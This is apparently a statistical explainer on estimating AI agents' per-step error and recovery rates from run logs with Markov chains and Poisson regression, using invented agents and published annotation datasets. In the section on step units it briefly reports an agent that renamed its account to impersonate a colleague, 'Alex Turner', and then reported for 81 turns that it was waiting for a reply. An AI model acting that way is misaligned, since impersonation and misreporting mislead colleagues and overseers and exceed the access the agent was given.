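# Regression models for the error and recovery rates of AI agents across models, scaffolds and task types

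## What error and recovery rates are, and what a pass rate leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as writing a command, clicking a button or calling a tool, and using each result to decide what to do next. The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is the software that prompts the model, carries out its actions and returns the results. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It consists of steps, each made up of a model output, the action in it and the result. After the run, a checker, often a set of automatic tests, accepts or rejects the outcome. The agent's pass rate is the share of its runs that the checker accepts.

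Agents often make errors on long tasks, and they often recover. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A pass rate counts those runs the same as runs without errors, while error and recovery rates distinguish them. The error rate is how often, per step, a run that is on track goes wrong. The recovery rate is how often, per step, a run that has gone wrong gets back on track. A regression model estimates both rates from step-by-step logs and lets each depend on covariates, which are recorded features such as the model version, scaffold, tools or task type.

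### Four states and the moves between them

At every step, a run is in one of four states. It is *working* if no uncorrected mistake stands in the way of the task, and *in error* if one does. The other two states, *passed* and *failed*, are final.

Two runs show the difference between an error that an agent recovers from and one that it doesn't. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes data from a run in which a web agent looking up a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" there at step 4. The agent noticed at step 5, but the error lasted until step 8, when it reopened the airline's site and resumed the query. Zhao and colleagues describe a run of GPT-5 under the scaffold Terminus2 in which the agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent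 assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23.

Four chances govern the moves, each of them per step:

- $s$, the chance that a working run passes;
- $e$, the chance that a working run falls into error (error onset);
- $r$, the chance that a run in error returns to working (recovery);
- $f$, the chance that a run in error fails.

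Otherwise the run stays in its current state, with chance $1-s-e$ if it is working and $1-r-f$ if it is in error. The chances $s$, $e$, $r$ and $f$ are transition rates per step. If $e = 0.05$, about five of every hundred steps spent working end in an error.

Real logs don't fit this scheme perfectly. In the four-state model, a run in error has to recover before it can pass, yet Duan and colleagues found that 20.6% of the runs that recovered from none of their annotated errors still completed the task. Presumably some of those errors were harmless, or the agent got around them in a way the annotators didn't count as recovery. An analyst can either allow a direct move from error to passed or count as errors only the mistakes that would block the task, though the stricter definition takes more judgement to apply.

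The other difficulty is deciding when a run has failed. For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked the step after which no correct recovery followed. The median was around step 12, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Recording the failure at that earlier step shortens the time in error. The same numbers of recoveries and failures are then divided by fewer steps, so $r$ and $f$ both increase while their ratio stays the same.

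### From the four rates to a pass probability

The usual calculation for long tasks leaves out recovery. If a task needs $N$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently, it gets them all right with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$, that probability falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and point out that the calculation is only a baseline.

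To put recovery back in, follow a run from its start. For some number of steps it simply stays working. Sooner or later it leaves, either by passing or by falling into error, and since the steps spent waiting favour neither exit, it passes with chance $s/(s+e)$ and errs with chance $e/(s+e)$. A run in error also stays there for a while and then leaves, by recovering with chance

$$c = \frac{r}{r+f}$$

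or by failing with chance $1-c$. The quantity $c$ is the recovered share, the fraction of errors that end in recovery. A recovered run is working again, and here the model makes its big assumption: the chances depend only on the current state, so the run is exactly as well placed as it was at the beginning. Statisticians call this the Markov assumption. The pass probability $P$ must then satisfy

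$$P = \frac{s}{s+e} + \frac{e}{s+e}\,c\,P,$$

where the first term covers runs that pass without ever erring and the second covers runs that err, recover and start afresh. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{s}{s + e(1-c)}.$$

A run makes errors it never recovers from at rate $e(1-c)$ and passes at rate $s$, and its outcome depends on which happens first. With no recovery, the probability of passing reduces to $s/(s+e)$.

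Since only the product counts, very different agents can have the same pass rate. Take two invented ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passing, $s$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error onset, $e$ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Recovery, $r$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Failing from error, $f$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recovered share, $c$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pass probability, $P$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average errors per run | 0.67 | 1.33 |
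| Average steps per run | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Passing runs with at least one error | 25% | 50% |

B errs twice as often as A but recovers from three quarters of its errors, compared with half for A, so both pass two thirds of the time. Their runs also have the same average length, and a limit of 20 steps would cut both pass rates to just under half, so the usual summary figures would not distinguish them.

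The two agents' pass rates diverge when conditions change. Wang and colleagues observe that an operator can reset a test database but cannot take back a sent message. If both agents move to work where nothing can be undone, so that $r = 0$, A passes half the time and B a third. An operator who had compared only their earlier pass rates could not have predicted this difference.

The agents also differ in how much their recovery rates must rise to produce the same gain. Halving $e$ raises either agent's pass rate to 80%. To reach 80% through recovery alone, A has to raise $r$ from 0.10 to 0.30, and B from 0.30 to 0.70. B needs the larger increase because it already recovers from most of its errors and the rest are harder to recover from.

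Researchers disagree about whether reliability on long tasks depends more on avoiding errors or on recovering from them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that the problem is less that agents make errors often than that they fail to find and correct them unaided. In support of this view, Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with a small chain in which a run has a 0.03 chance of error per step and a run in error has a 0.05 chance of irreversible failure. Raising the recovery chance from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs surviving after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and they conclude that long-run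 survival depends mainly on recovery.

That conclusion is too strong, because it comes from varying recovery while holding error onset fixed. In the same chain, cutting onset from 0.03 to about 0.006 with no recovery also gives roughly 0.6. In the formula for $P$, halving $e$ has exactly the same effect as halving $1-c$. Data are needed to show which is easier to improve and which one today's agents really differ on.

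Claude Sonnet 4 passed 35% of tasks in Zhao and colleagues' collection under both MiniSWE, a lightweight scaffold, and OpenHands, a fuller platform. These equal pass rates don't show whether the agents made the same number of errors. The pooled figures allow a rough calculation. Of the 1,794 runs, 34% passed, and 29% of those passes showed no observable error, so about one run in ten passed without one. In the model, $s/(s+e) = 0.10$ makes error onset about nine times as frequent as passing, and a pass rate of 34% then requires a recovered share near 0.8. These figures should not be treated as estimates, because the calculation assumes the same rates for all 21 agents and 89 tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same totals with quite different rates. Duan and colleagues counted recoveries directly, for other agents and under another definition of error, and found rates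 of 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks.

Papers also use "recovery" for several different quantities. Duan and colleagues report the recovered share $c$. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, defines its recovery rate as the probability of a correct action immediately after a mistake, which is closer to $r$. *Bench2Robust* (2026) estimates how often an episode still succeeds after a given tool hits a given error, which is $cP$ in the four-state model. The values of $c$, $r$ and $cP$ are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.33 for agent A, and 0.75, 0.30 and 0.50 for agent B.

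### What a regression adds

The simplest way to estimate the four rates is to count moves separately for each agent. Zhao and colleagues' collection crosses three scaffolds with seven models, which gives 21 chains and 84 rates. Splitting the tasks into five categories raises the number of rates to 420, many of them estimated from only a few recoveries or none.

A regression fits one statistical model to all the runs at once. Each of the four rates gets a baseline, plus a multiplier (a rate ratio) for each scaffold, AI model and task category. For the same grid, that is 13 numbers per rate and 52 in all. Every run under OpenHands helps to estimate the OpenHands multiplier, whichever AI model was used. This assumes that OpenHands changes the error rate by the same factor for every AI model. Zhao and colleagues' pass rates give some reason to doubt that, since moving from MiniSWE to OpenHands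 raised GPT-5's pass rate from 34% to 45% but lowered Devstral 2's from 36% to 31%. A regression can include extra terms for particular pairs of AI model and scaffold, but this adds more numbers to estimate.

Covariates also make comparisons fairer. In Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of their errors and agents built on Kimi K2.5 from 60.9%, a gap of five points. On the tasks where all three models studied made errors, the figures were 64.4% and 52.7%, a gap of 11.7 points. Kimi's errors on the other tasks were evidently easier to recover from. A regression that includes the task can adjust for this difference between tasks while still using all the data.

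A more basic reason to let the rates vary is that constant rates do not fit the data. Recovery on the desktop tasks took a median of two steps, and the longest took 78. If every run in error had the same chance of recovering at each step, a median of two steps would make a 78-step recovery rarer than one in a hundred billion, yet Duan and colleagues found one among only 600 recoveries. The pooled errors must be a mixture of some that agents fix at once and some that take them much longer. Recovery may also depend on what happened earlier in the run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. That looks like learning within the run, although the types of error that repeat may be easier to fix.

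Using one model for all agents assumes that the same states make sense for all of them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns state machines from logs, and a single machine fitted the behaviour of four different chat models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of conversations between agents and users. This gives only mild, general support for a common structure, because the machine's states describe what the agent is doing, not whether it is in error.

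### Where the idea comes from, and how far agent studies have gone

A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An absorbing chain has states, such as passed and failed, that it never leaves. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) credits the standard treatment of this mathematics to J. G. Kemeny and J. L. Snell's book *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) and its use in software reliability to a 1980 paper by R. C. Cheung.

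Covariates entered multi-state models through medicine, where patients fall ill, improve and die much as runs err, recover and fail. Jackson (2011), in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*, describes 614 heart-transplant patients whom doctors examined about once a year for disease of the new heart's arteries. The states were no disease, mild disease, severe disease and death, and patients could move back as well as forward. The model gave each move its own rate and let patient characteristics affect each rate differently. People who had needed the transplant because of ischaemic heart disease developed artery disease at a rate 56% higher than others, but the data showed no clear effect on their recovery from the mild form. Jackson credits the underlying model to Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1985) and Kay (1986), who dealt with patients seen only at intervals. Agent logs record every step, but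 someone has to read them and judge whether a run is in error, whereas an angiogram shows the state of an artery.

For agents, the parts of this method are spread across separate papers. Zhao and colleagues and Duan and colleagues annotated real runs and described what they found, but did not fit a transition model. The chain of Wang and colleagues uses illustrative numbers and has no passed state, so every run eventually fails. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, software that fits one absorbing chain per agent framework, without covariates and so far only on synthetic logs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a regression to agent steps, with experimental condition and model family as covariates, but only for a single event, the first "claim", which ends the episode. *Modeling Transition Dynamics and Network Structure in Cross-National Process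 Data* (2026) comes closest to the full model, with many states, covariates, and estimates that share information across countries, but its logs are of human respondents.

No published study seems to estimate all four rates, with covariates, from the logs of real agents. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. They gave open-weight models chains of up to eight tool calls and defined three states: clean, corrupted by a malformed call, and corrupted by a call that ran but was wrong. Each kind of corruption had its own recovery rate.

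Noorain and colleagues found that none of the 580 corrupted steps that had a successor was followed by a correct step, because of how they scored the steps. A call counted as correct only if it matched a fixed reference sequence, and after a first mistake the AI model could no longer work out the reference values, which depended on constants hidden inside the tools. The expected number of recoveries by chance was 0.0058. An agent that always corrected itself sensibly would therefore have produced the same data as one that never did. The fitting software reported no problem, but it estimated the severity of corruption, another parameter of the statistical model, at 0.92 and 0.73, when its value under that scoring rule was exactly 1. When they rescored the same outputs by whether each call correctly continued from the value the AI model actually held, severity was 0.15 for one AI model and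 0.32 for another.

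## Building the table of transitions from agent logs

A scoring rule caused the missing recoveries in Noorain and colleagues' experiment, and fitting a model afterward could not restore them. Anyone who estimates error and recovery rates has to choose similar rules to turn logs into a table of transitions. For each agent and state, the table gives the number of steps that runs spent in the state and the number of times they left it by each exit. Dividing exits by steps gives the rates.

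### Assigning a state to every step

For each step, the analyst decides whether the run was working or in error when the step began and when it ended. The step counts toward the state at its start, and the state at its end shows whether the run changed state. In the flight-search run, the agent made its mistake at step 3 and recovered at step 8. Steps 1 to 3 therefore count as working steps, with an onset at step 3, and steps 4 to 8 count as error steps, with a recovery at step 8.

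The label for each step has to describe the state of the run, not only the latest action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* includes a collection called TRAVERSE, in which each step of the coding and terminal runs is labeled "correct" or "incorrect". In software engineering, an incorrect step followed 3.0% of correct steps and 40.4% of incorrect steps. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The remaining 59.6% and 41.9% of incorrect steps do not give recovery rates, because a correct step can leave an earlier error in place. For example, an agent that is building a website in the wrong directory can still write good pages. About 84% of the failed runs ended on a step labeled "correct".

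A run should therefore stay in error until something in the log shows that the mistake or its effect is gone. For each error, Duan and colleagues' annotators wrote down what would count as such evidence, and dated the recovery to the first step that met the criterion. If several errors overlap, the run is in error until the agent has corrected all of them.

Reading logs this closely is slow, but faster methods miss many mistakes. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) covers 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and finds errors by searching the environment's responses for 15 kinds of trouble, such as failed tests and timeouts. This search can't find mistakes that produce no message, and it also flags tests that an agent makes fail on purpose to reproduce a bug. Language models that read the whole run often miss the first mistake too. In *Locating Hidden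 Failures*, the best of six models identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs, and the model with the smallest average error was off by about seven steps. Human annotators agreed much better, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 on the step of the first mistake.

### Counting moves and steps at risk

Once the states are defined, we build the table by counting. A step is at risk of a move out of a state if it began in that state. The full table below covers the invented agents A and B, each with 75 runs.

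| Agent | State | Steps at risk | Stayed | Error onsets | Passes | Recoveries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| A | In error | 250 | 200 | – | – | 25 | 25 |
| B | Working | 1,000 | 850 | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| B | In error | 250 | 150 | – | – | 75 | 25 |

Dividing the number of events by the number of steps in which they could occur gives back the rates that defined the two agents. For A, the error onset rate is 50/1,000 = 0.05 and the recovery rate is 25/250 = 0.10. The step counts matter as much as the event counts. B recovered 75 times in 250 steps in error, three times as often as A, but if those recoveries had taken 750 steps, its recovery rate would have equalled A's.

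The table also lets us check the labelling, because runs must leave each state as often as they enter it. A's runs entered the working state 100 times (75 starts and 25 recoveries) and left it 100 times (50 passes and 50 onsets). They entered the error state 50 times and left it 50 times.

Real annotations can fail this check. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, 588 of the 2,518 runs failed without any single mistake that annotators could mark as where the failure began. Those runs would leave the working state without entering the error state. An analyst can mark an approximate onset or add a direct transition from working to failed. Dropping the runs is worse, because they make up about 43% of all failures, and the collection's pass rate would rise from roughly 46% to 60%.

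Runs that hit a step limit need a separate mark, because a benchmark scores them as failures even though the agent might have recovered with more steps. Statisticians call these runs censored. A censored run contributes all its steps at risk and every move it made before the limit, but no final exit. Suppose 10 of A's 25 failures were runs that the limit stopped while they were in error. The failure rate is then 15/250 = 0.06, the recovery rate is still 0.10, and the recovered share rises from 50% to 0.10/0.16, or 62.5%. Dividing recoveries by errors would still give 50%, because it counts every unfinished error as a failure. Duan and colleagues' recovered shares have this limitation, since they label the other errors "not recovered within the observed trace".

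Crashes can also end runs early. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, for signs of problems that arose outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, Magentic-One, a model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then gave a final answer that no agent had written. Counting these runs as ordinary failures blames the agents for exits they did not cause. Excluding crashed runs, as Zhao and colleagues did with 1,197, loses the steps before the crash and makes the remaining runs unrepresentative if long runs crash more often. Treating each crashed run as censored at the crash keeps those steps but assumes that crashes are unrelated to how the run was going. That's plausible for a server outage but less so when an agent fills up its own disk.

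The analyst adds covariates last. Each row needs the exact model version, the scaffold and its version, the tools available, the task category, and identifiers for the task and the run. If the analyst uses only covariates that stay fixed during a run and assumes constant rates, all steps with the same covariates can be merged into one row per state without losing information about the rates. Zhao and colleagues' 63,000 steps would shrink to at most 210 rows (21 agents × 5 task categories × 2 states). Covariates that change during a run, such as the step number or the count of earlier errors, require smaller groups or one row per step.

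### TraceToChain, the nearest existing software

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) describes TraceToChain, a tool that automates most of this procedure. It first turns each step into a list of numbers, using either simple rules (the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, the error code) or a language model's encoding of the agent's reasoning. It then groups similar steps by Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least internal variation. A silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own group than to the next nearest, determines the number of groups. These groups become the states of the chain, and each run ends in success or failure.

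Next the software counts the moves and smooths the counts. If $c_i$ is the number of observed moves out of a state (staying put included), $c_{ij}$ the number that went to state $j$, and $m$ the number of groups, the estimated chance of the move is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary move to every destination. With two groups, working and in error, A's recovery rate would rise only slightly, from 0.100 to 26/254 = 0.102. An agent with 10 steps in error and no recoveries would get 1/14 = 0.071 instead of zero, so when recoveries are scarce, much of the estimate comes from the smoothing. The formula also gives a small chance, 1/1,004 in A's case, to a direct move from working to failed, which is impossible in the four-state model.

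Two checks follow. The first tests the Markov assumption. The software fits one ordinary chain and one that also remembers the previous state, and compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2-\ell_1)+2(k_2-k_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the chains with one and two steps of memory, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of parameters. A positive $\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}$ favours the one-step chain. The other check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of steps taken in successful runs and the one the fitted chain predicts. The software accepts a chain only if $\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}$ is positive and the test's p-value is above 0.05.

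To show why both checks are necessary, the developers simulated 15 sets of runs from a process with two steps of memory. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of them, while the AIC check rejected all 15. The combined rule rejected none of 30 sets from a true one-step chain.

The main trial of TraceToChain used 400 simulated runs for each of seven frameworks. The simulation based its transitions on a published catalogue of agent failures, added noise to the step features and cut off about 5% of the runs. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and used it to predict the other half.

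| Simulated framework | States found | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | p-value | Largest error in predicted success by a given step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5 | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.048 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 0.031 | 0.992 | 0.052 |
| CoT agent | 5 | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| Toolformer | 5 | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.052 |
| BabyAGI | 6 | 0.047 | 0.776 | 0.053 |
| AutoGPT | 6 | 0.032 | 0.987 | 0.039 |
| AgentBench | 5 | 0.032 | 0.988 | 0.021 |

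The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. This is a good result for the software but a weak test of the idea, because the runs were simulated from the same kind of chain that the software fits. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also used only the successful runs among the 200 in each test half, which limits its power to detect a bad fit. The developers left raw logs from SWE-bench and tau-bench for later work because those need stable definitions of the step features. Real logs would probably fail the memory check if errors that agents fix quickly shared one state with errors that persist.

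The bigger problem for error and recovery rates is that the states describe what the agent is doing, not whether it has made an error. In a related exercise with the same frameworks, the states had names such as "plan", "tool call", "retry" and "reflect". An agent can plan and call tools while badly mistaken, and none of these is an error state from which it could recover. The software also takes no covariates, so an analyst who wants to compare scaffolds has to fit a separate chain for each, and the clustering may not find the same states each time. In the table above, it found five states for some frameworks and six for others.

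Chains of activities are easier to count from real logs. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) estimates one from every tool call by the agents in ten simulated worlds, then estimates it again in each world to see how much the results vary. It includes only states with at least 20 visits. This minimum is more transparent than smoothing, but in an error table it would remove the agents that seldom err.

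### Labels made in hindsight

Many researchers label only the "decisive" error, the one that led to the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators received each failed run together with its outcome and marked the earliest step that directly caused the failure. Such labels are useful for debugging but unsuitable for a transition table, because an error that the agent corrected can't be decisive, so the recovery rate is zero by definition.

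Agents A and B show how much information is lost. If annotators mark only the errors that ended in failure, the steps that the agents spent in recovered errors count as working steps. On average the table becomes:

| | A, all errors | B, all errors | A, decisive only | B, decisive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,188 |
| Steps in error | 250 | 250 | 125 | 63 |
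| Error onsets | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Recoveries | 25 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Error onset rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Recovery rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate from error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two agents now seem to make errors equally often, and B seems to fail twice as fast as A after an error. The fit would not reveal the mistake, since both versions of the table predict the correct pass rate of two thirds.

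Selecting runs can produce the same effect. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes generating extra data by restarting agents from a random step with instructions to make an error, and labelling that step decisive if the run then fails. This excludes any run in which the agent recovered and succeeded. AFTraj-2K, described in *ReCast* (2026), has 1,114 failed runs with decisive errors and 1,162 successful ones, but the successful runs had to pass a check for coherent steps, which probably removed many with recovered errors. The bias can also go the other way. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes GUI-Reflection, a set of 8,640 runs on mobile devices, made by inserting errors into successful runs and following each error immediately with a reflection and a fix. Its recovery rate is close to one per step by construction.

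Better labels judge each step on what the agent could have known at the time. *Locating Hidden Failures* does this by defining an error as a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence then available, and takes the run off any path to a solution. Of the runs with a first mistake, 30.5% still succeeded. That figure measures recovery by the final outcome, so it corresponds to $cP$ and not to the recovered share.

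Labels of the decisive step can also place the onset too late. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the origin of the failure in 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of them it found the origin before the human-labelled decisive step. Using the later step as the onset counts steps already in error in the working row, which makes onsets look rarer and failures look faster.

### Steps that differ between scaffolds

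Even with good labels, the rates depend on what counts as a step. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 agent actions, but its log contained 201 events, so counting events instead of actions would roughly halve every rate. If the scaffold had let the agent sleep for ten minutes at a time, the agent could have made the same mistake with the same result but waited two or three turns instead of 81.

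Scaffolds log their work in different ways, which matters when comparing them. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* covers 43 agent frameworks, whose logs required 45 separate parsers. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the "span" as its unit, which is a stretch of the log that belongs together by meaning.

Suppose a scaffold records two of A's actions as one step. A's table then has 500 working steps and 125 steps in error but the same moves, so all four rates double. A seems to make errors twice as often and to recover twice as fast. Its recovered share stays at 50% and it still makes 0.67 errors per run, because time cancels out of both.

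The cancellation is imperfect when recoveries are quick, because an error that begins and ends within one merged step disappears from the log. With steps twice as long, about 15 of B's 100 errors would disappear, but only two or three of A's 50. B's recovered share would fall from 75% to about 71%. Recoveries as quick as those in Duan and colleagues' desktop runs would often disappear.

The best remedy is to choose a unit that every log contains, usually one action by the agent, and to split any step that bundles several. Where the logs don't allow this, tokens or elapsed minutes can replace steps in the denominator, although minutes also reflect server speed. If no common unit exists, only ratios of rates are safe to compare. A scaffold that multiplies all four rates by the same factor may differ only in its unit, but a difference in units can't fully explain a scaffold that doubles the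 recovery rate and leaves the failure rate unchanged.

### What the released logs record

Building a transition table for agents requires a collection of logs that covers several models, scaffolds and task types and marks the start and end of every error. Each existing collection lacks at least one of these features.

| Collection | Runs | Agents | Tasks | Onset | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
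| Duan and colleagues | 1,259 | 3 models on desktop tasks, 1 on web tasks | Desktop, web | Every error | Every error, if within the run |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,794 | 7 models × 3 scaffolds | Terminal | Decisive error in failed runs | In successful runs |
| TRAVERSE | 1,423 | Up to 12 models, 6 scaffolds | Coding, terminal, science | First mistake | By final outcome |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* | 2,790 | 3 models × 2 scaffolds | Research questions | Every span with an error | Only as a type of activity |
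| *Same Signal, Different Semantics* | 64,380 | 126 configurations, 43 frameworks | Coding | Visible errors only | End of a streak of visible errors |
| Who&When | 184 | 2 multi-agent systems | Question answering | Decisive error | None, all runs failed |
| AFTraj-2K | 2,276 | 3 multi-agent frameworks | Coding, maths, question answering | Decisive error in failed runs | None |
| ProCUA-SFT | 93,566 | 1 model | Desktop | None | None |

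ProCUA-SFT, which *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes, is the largest collection, but its failed runs are labelled only for the final failure. Duan and colleagues' collection is the only one in the table that marks the onset and recovery of each error, but it has no grid of models and scaffolds. Zhao and colleagues' collection has such a grid but doesn't label recoveries in failed runs. Those 1,794 runs are public, so adding the missing labels to them is probably the quickest way to build a full table of transitions for real agents.

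## Fitting the regression on transition rates

Dividing moves by steps at risk estimates each agent's rates separately, while a regression relates the rates of many agents to their covariates. With only two agents, A and B, the regression returns the same rates as the division, so this case is a convenient check on the method. The regression also gives an interval for each comparison.

### The proportional-intensity model

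Let $m$ stand for one of the four moves: passing, error onset, recovery or failure from error. For a step with covariates $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the rate of move $m$ is

$$\lambda_m(x) = \lambda_{m0}\,\exp(\beta_{m1}x_1+\dots+\beta_{mk}x_k).$$

The baseline $\lambda_{m0}$ is the rate when every covariate is zero, and each $\exp(\beta)$ is a rate ratio. If $x_1$ is 1 under OpenHands and 0 under MiniSWE, switching to OpenHands multiplies the rate of move $m$ by $\exp(\beta_{m1})$. Statisticians call this the proportional-intensity model because a covariate changes a rate by the same proportion whatever the values of the other covariates.

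For a numerical covariate, the ratio applies to each one-unit increase and compounds over larger ones. In the heart-transplant data, Jackson estimated that each extra year of the donor's age raised the rate of artery disease by 1.9%, so a donor 20 years older would raise it by about 46%. An analyst who enters an agent's context length in thousands of tokens likewise assumes that every extra thousand multiplies the rate by the same factor.

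Each transition has its own coefficients, so the model uses four to describe the difference between A and B. A regression on pass rates would use only one, and its estimate would be zero.

Estimating four sets of coefficients takes a lot of data, and recoveries are usually the scarcest part. *msm models with covariates*, a set of course notes on the msm statistical package, gives an example from psoriatic arthritis in which patients made one of the moves only 37 times. According to the notes, ten covariates on that move would be too many, but three might be feasible, which is roughly 12 events per coefficient. By that rough standard, the 12 recovery ratios in Zhao and colleagues' grid would need about 150 recoveries, and more than 400 of the successful runs in that collection contain at least one. Adding a separate term for every pair of AI model and scaffold would double the number of recoveries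 needed.

### Why a Poisson regression fits the model

The standard way to estimate the coefficients is to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed moves for given values of the rates. Suppose time is continuous and a run enters the error state. It recovers at rate $r$ and fails at rate $f$, so the chance that it is still in error after time $u$ is $e^{-(r+f)u}$. A run that recovers after time $u$ in error contributes $r\,e^{-(r+f)u}$ to the likelihood, and one that fails after time $u$ contributes $f\,e^{-(r+f)u}$. A run that hits the step limit after time $u$ in error contributes $e^{-(r+f)u}$.

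Multiplying the contributions of all the errors gives

$$L(r,f) = r^{R}\,f^{F}\,e^{-(r+f)T},$$

where $R$ is the number of recoveries, $F$ the number of failures and $T$ the total time in error. The logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\ln L = (R\ln r - rT) + (F\ln f - fT).$$

Only the first part contains $r$, so an analyst can estimate recovery without modelling failure. Setting its derivative, $R/r - T$, to zero gives $r = R/T$, the same division as before.

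A Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur at a steady rate. If $R$ were a Poisson count with mean $rT$, its log-probability would be

$$R\ln(rT) - rT - \ln R!.$$

This differs from the first part of $\ln L$ only by terms that don't contain $r$, so the two expressions have their maximum at the same $r$ and the same curvature there. Any program for Poisson regression will therefore fit the recovery rate correctly. With covariates, the equation that it fits is

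$$\ln(\text{expected recoveries}) = \ln T + \ln r_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_kx_k.$$

The term $\ln T$ is an offset, meaning the program fixes its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. The other three transitions work the same way, with working steps as the time at risk for passing and error onset.

Rodríguez, in *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, proves the general result, in which the baseline may also change between time intervals. He credits it to independent papers by Holford in 1980 and by Laird and Olivier in 1981. Laird and Olivier's paper, *Covariance Analysis of Censored Survival Data Using Log-Linear Analysis Techniques*, adds that Aitkin and Clayton had also derived much of the theory in 1980. The moves don't have to follow a Poisson distribution, because the Poisson formula is used only to find the maximum. As Rodríguez points out, they clearly don't, since a run that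 recovers at its sixth step in error must have stayed in error for the first five.

### Agents A and B fitted by hand

For the recovery rate, let $x$ be 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B. With the counts from the transition table, the baseline is 0.10 and the coefficient is

$$\beta = \ln\frac{75/250}{25/250} = \ln 3 = 1.10.$$

The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. For the logarithm of a single rate the variance is one over the number of events, so for the difference between two log rates it is

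$$\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{75} = 0.053,$$

and the standard error is 0.23. The 95% interval for $\beta$ is $1.10 \pm 1.96 \times 0.23$. Taking exponentials gives a ratio of 3.0 with an interval from 1.9 to 4.7. The same calculation for the other moves completes the fit.

| Move | Rate for A | Ratio, B to A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Error onset | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
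| Recovery | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| Failure from error | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

B clearly errs more often and recovers faster. The failure ratio of 1.0 is much weaker evidence that the two agents fail equally fast, because its interval includes a rate 40% lower and one 70% higher. The width of these intervals depends on the number of events, so extra steps narrow them only by producing more events. Halving the width of the recovery interval on the log scale would take four times as many recoveries from each agent.

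In the statistical language R, one line fits the recovery rate:

```r
glm(recoveries ~ agent + offset(log(steps)), family = poisson)
```

A quick check is to fit the model without covariates. The exponential of the fitted constant must then equal total events divided by total exposure. Rodríguez does this with data on child deaths and gets 18.4 per thousand child-years from both calculations. For the recoveries of A and B together, the result should be 100/500, or 0.20.

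The hand fit treated a step as a unit of time, although a run can make at most one move per step. This makes the intervals slightly too wide when moves are frequent. A calculation that accounts for this limit gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.6 for the recovery ratio.

### The multinomial alternative, and three sizes for one advantage

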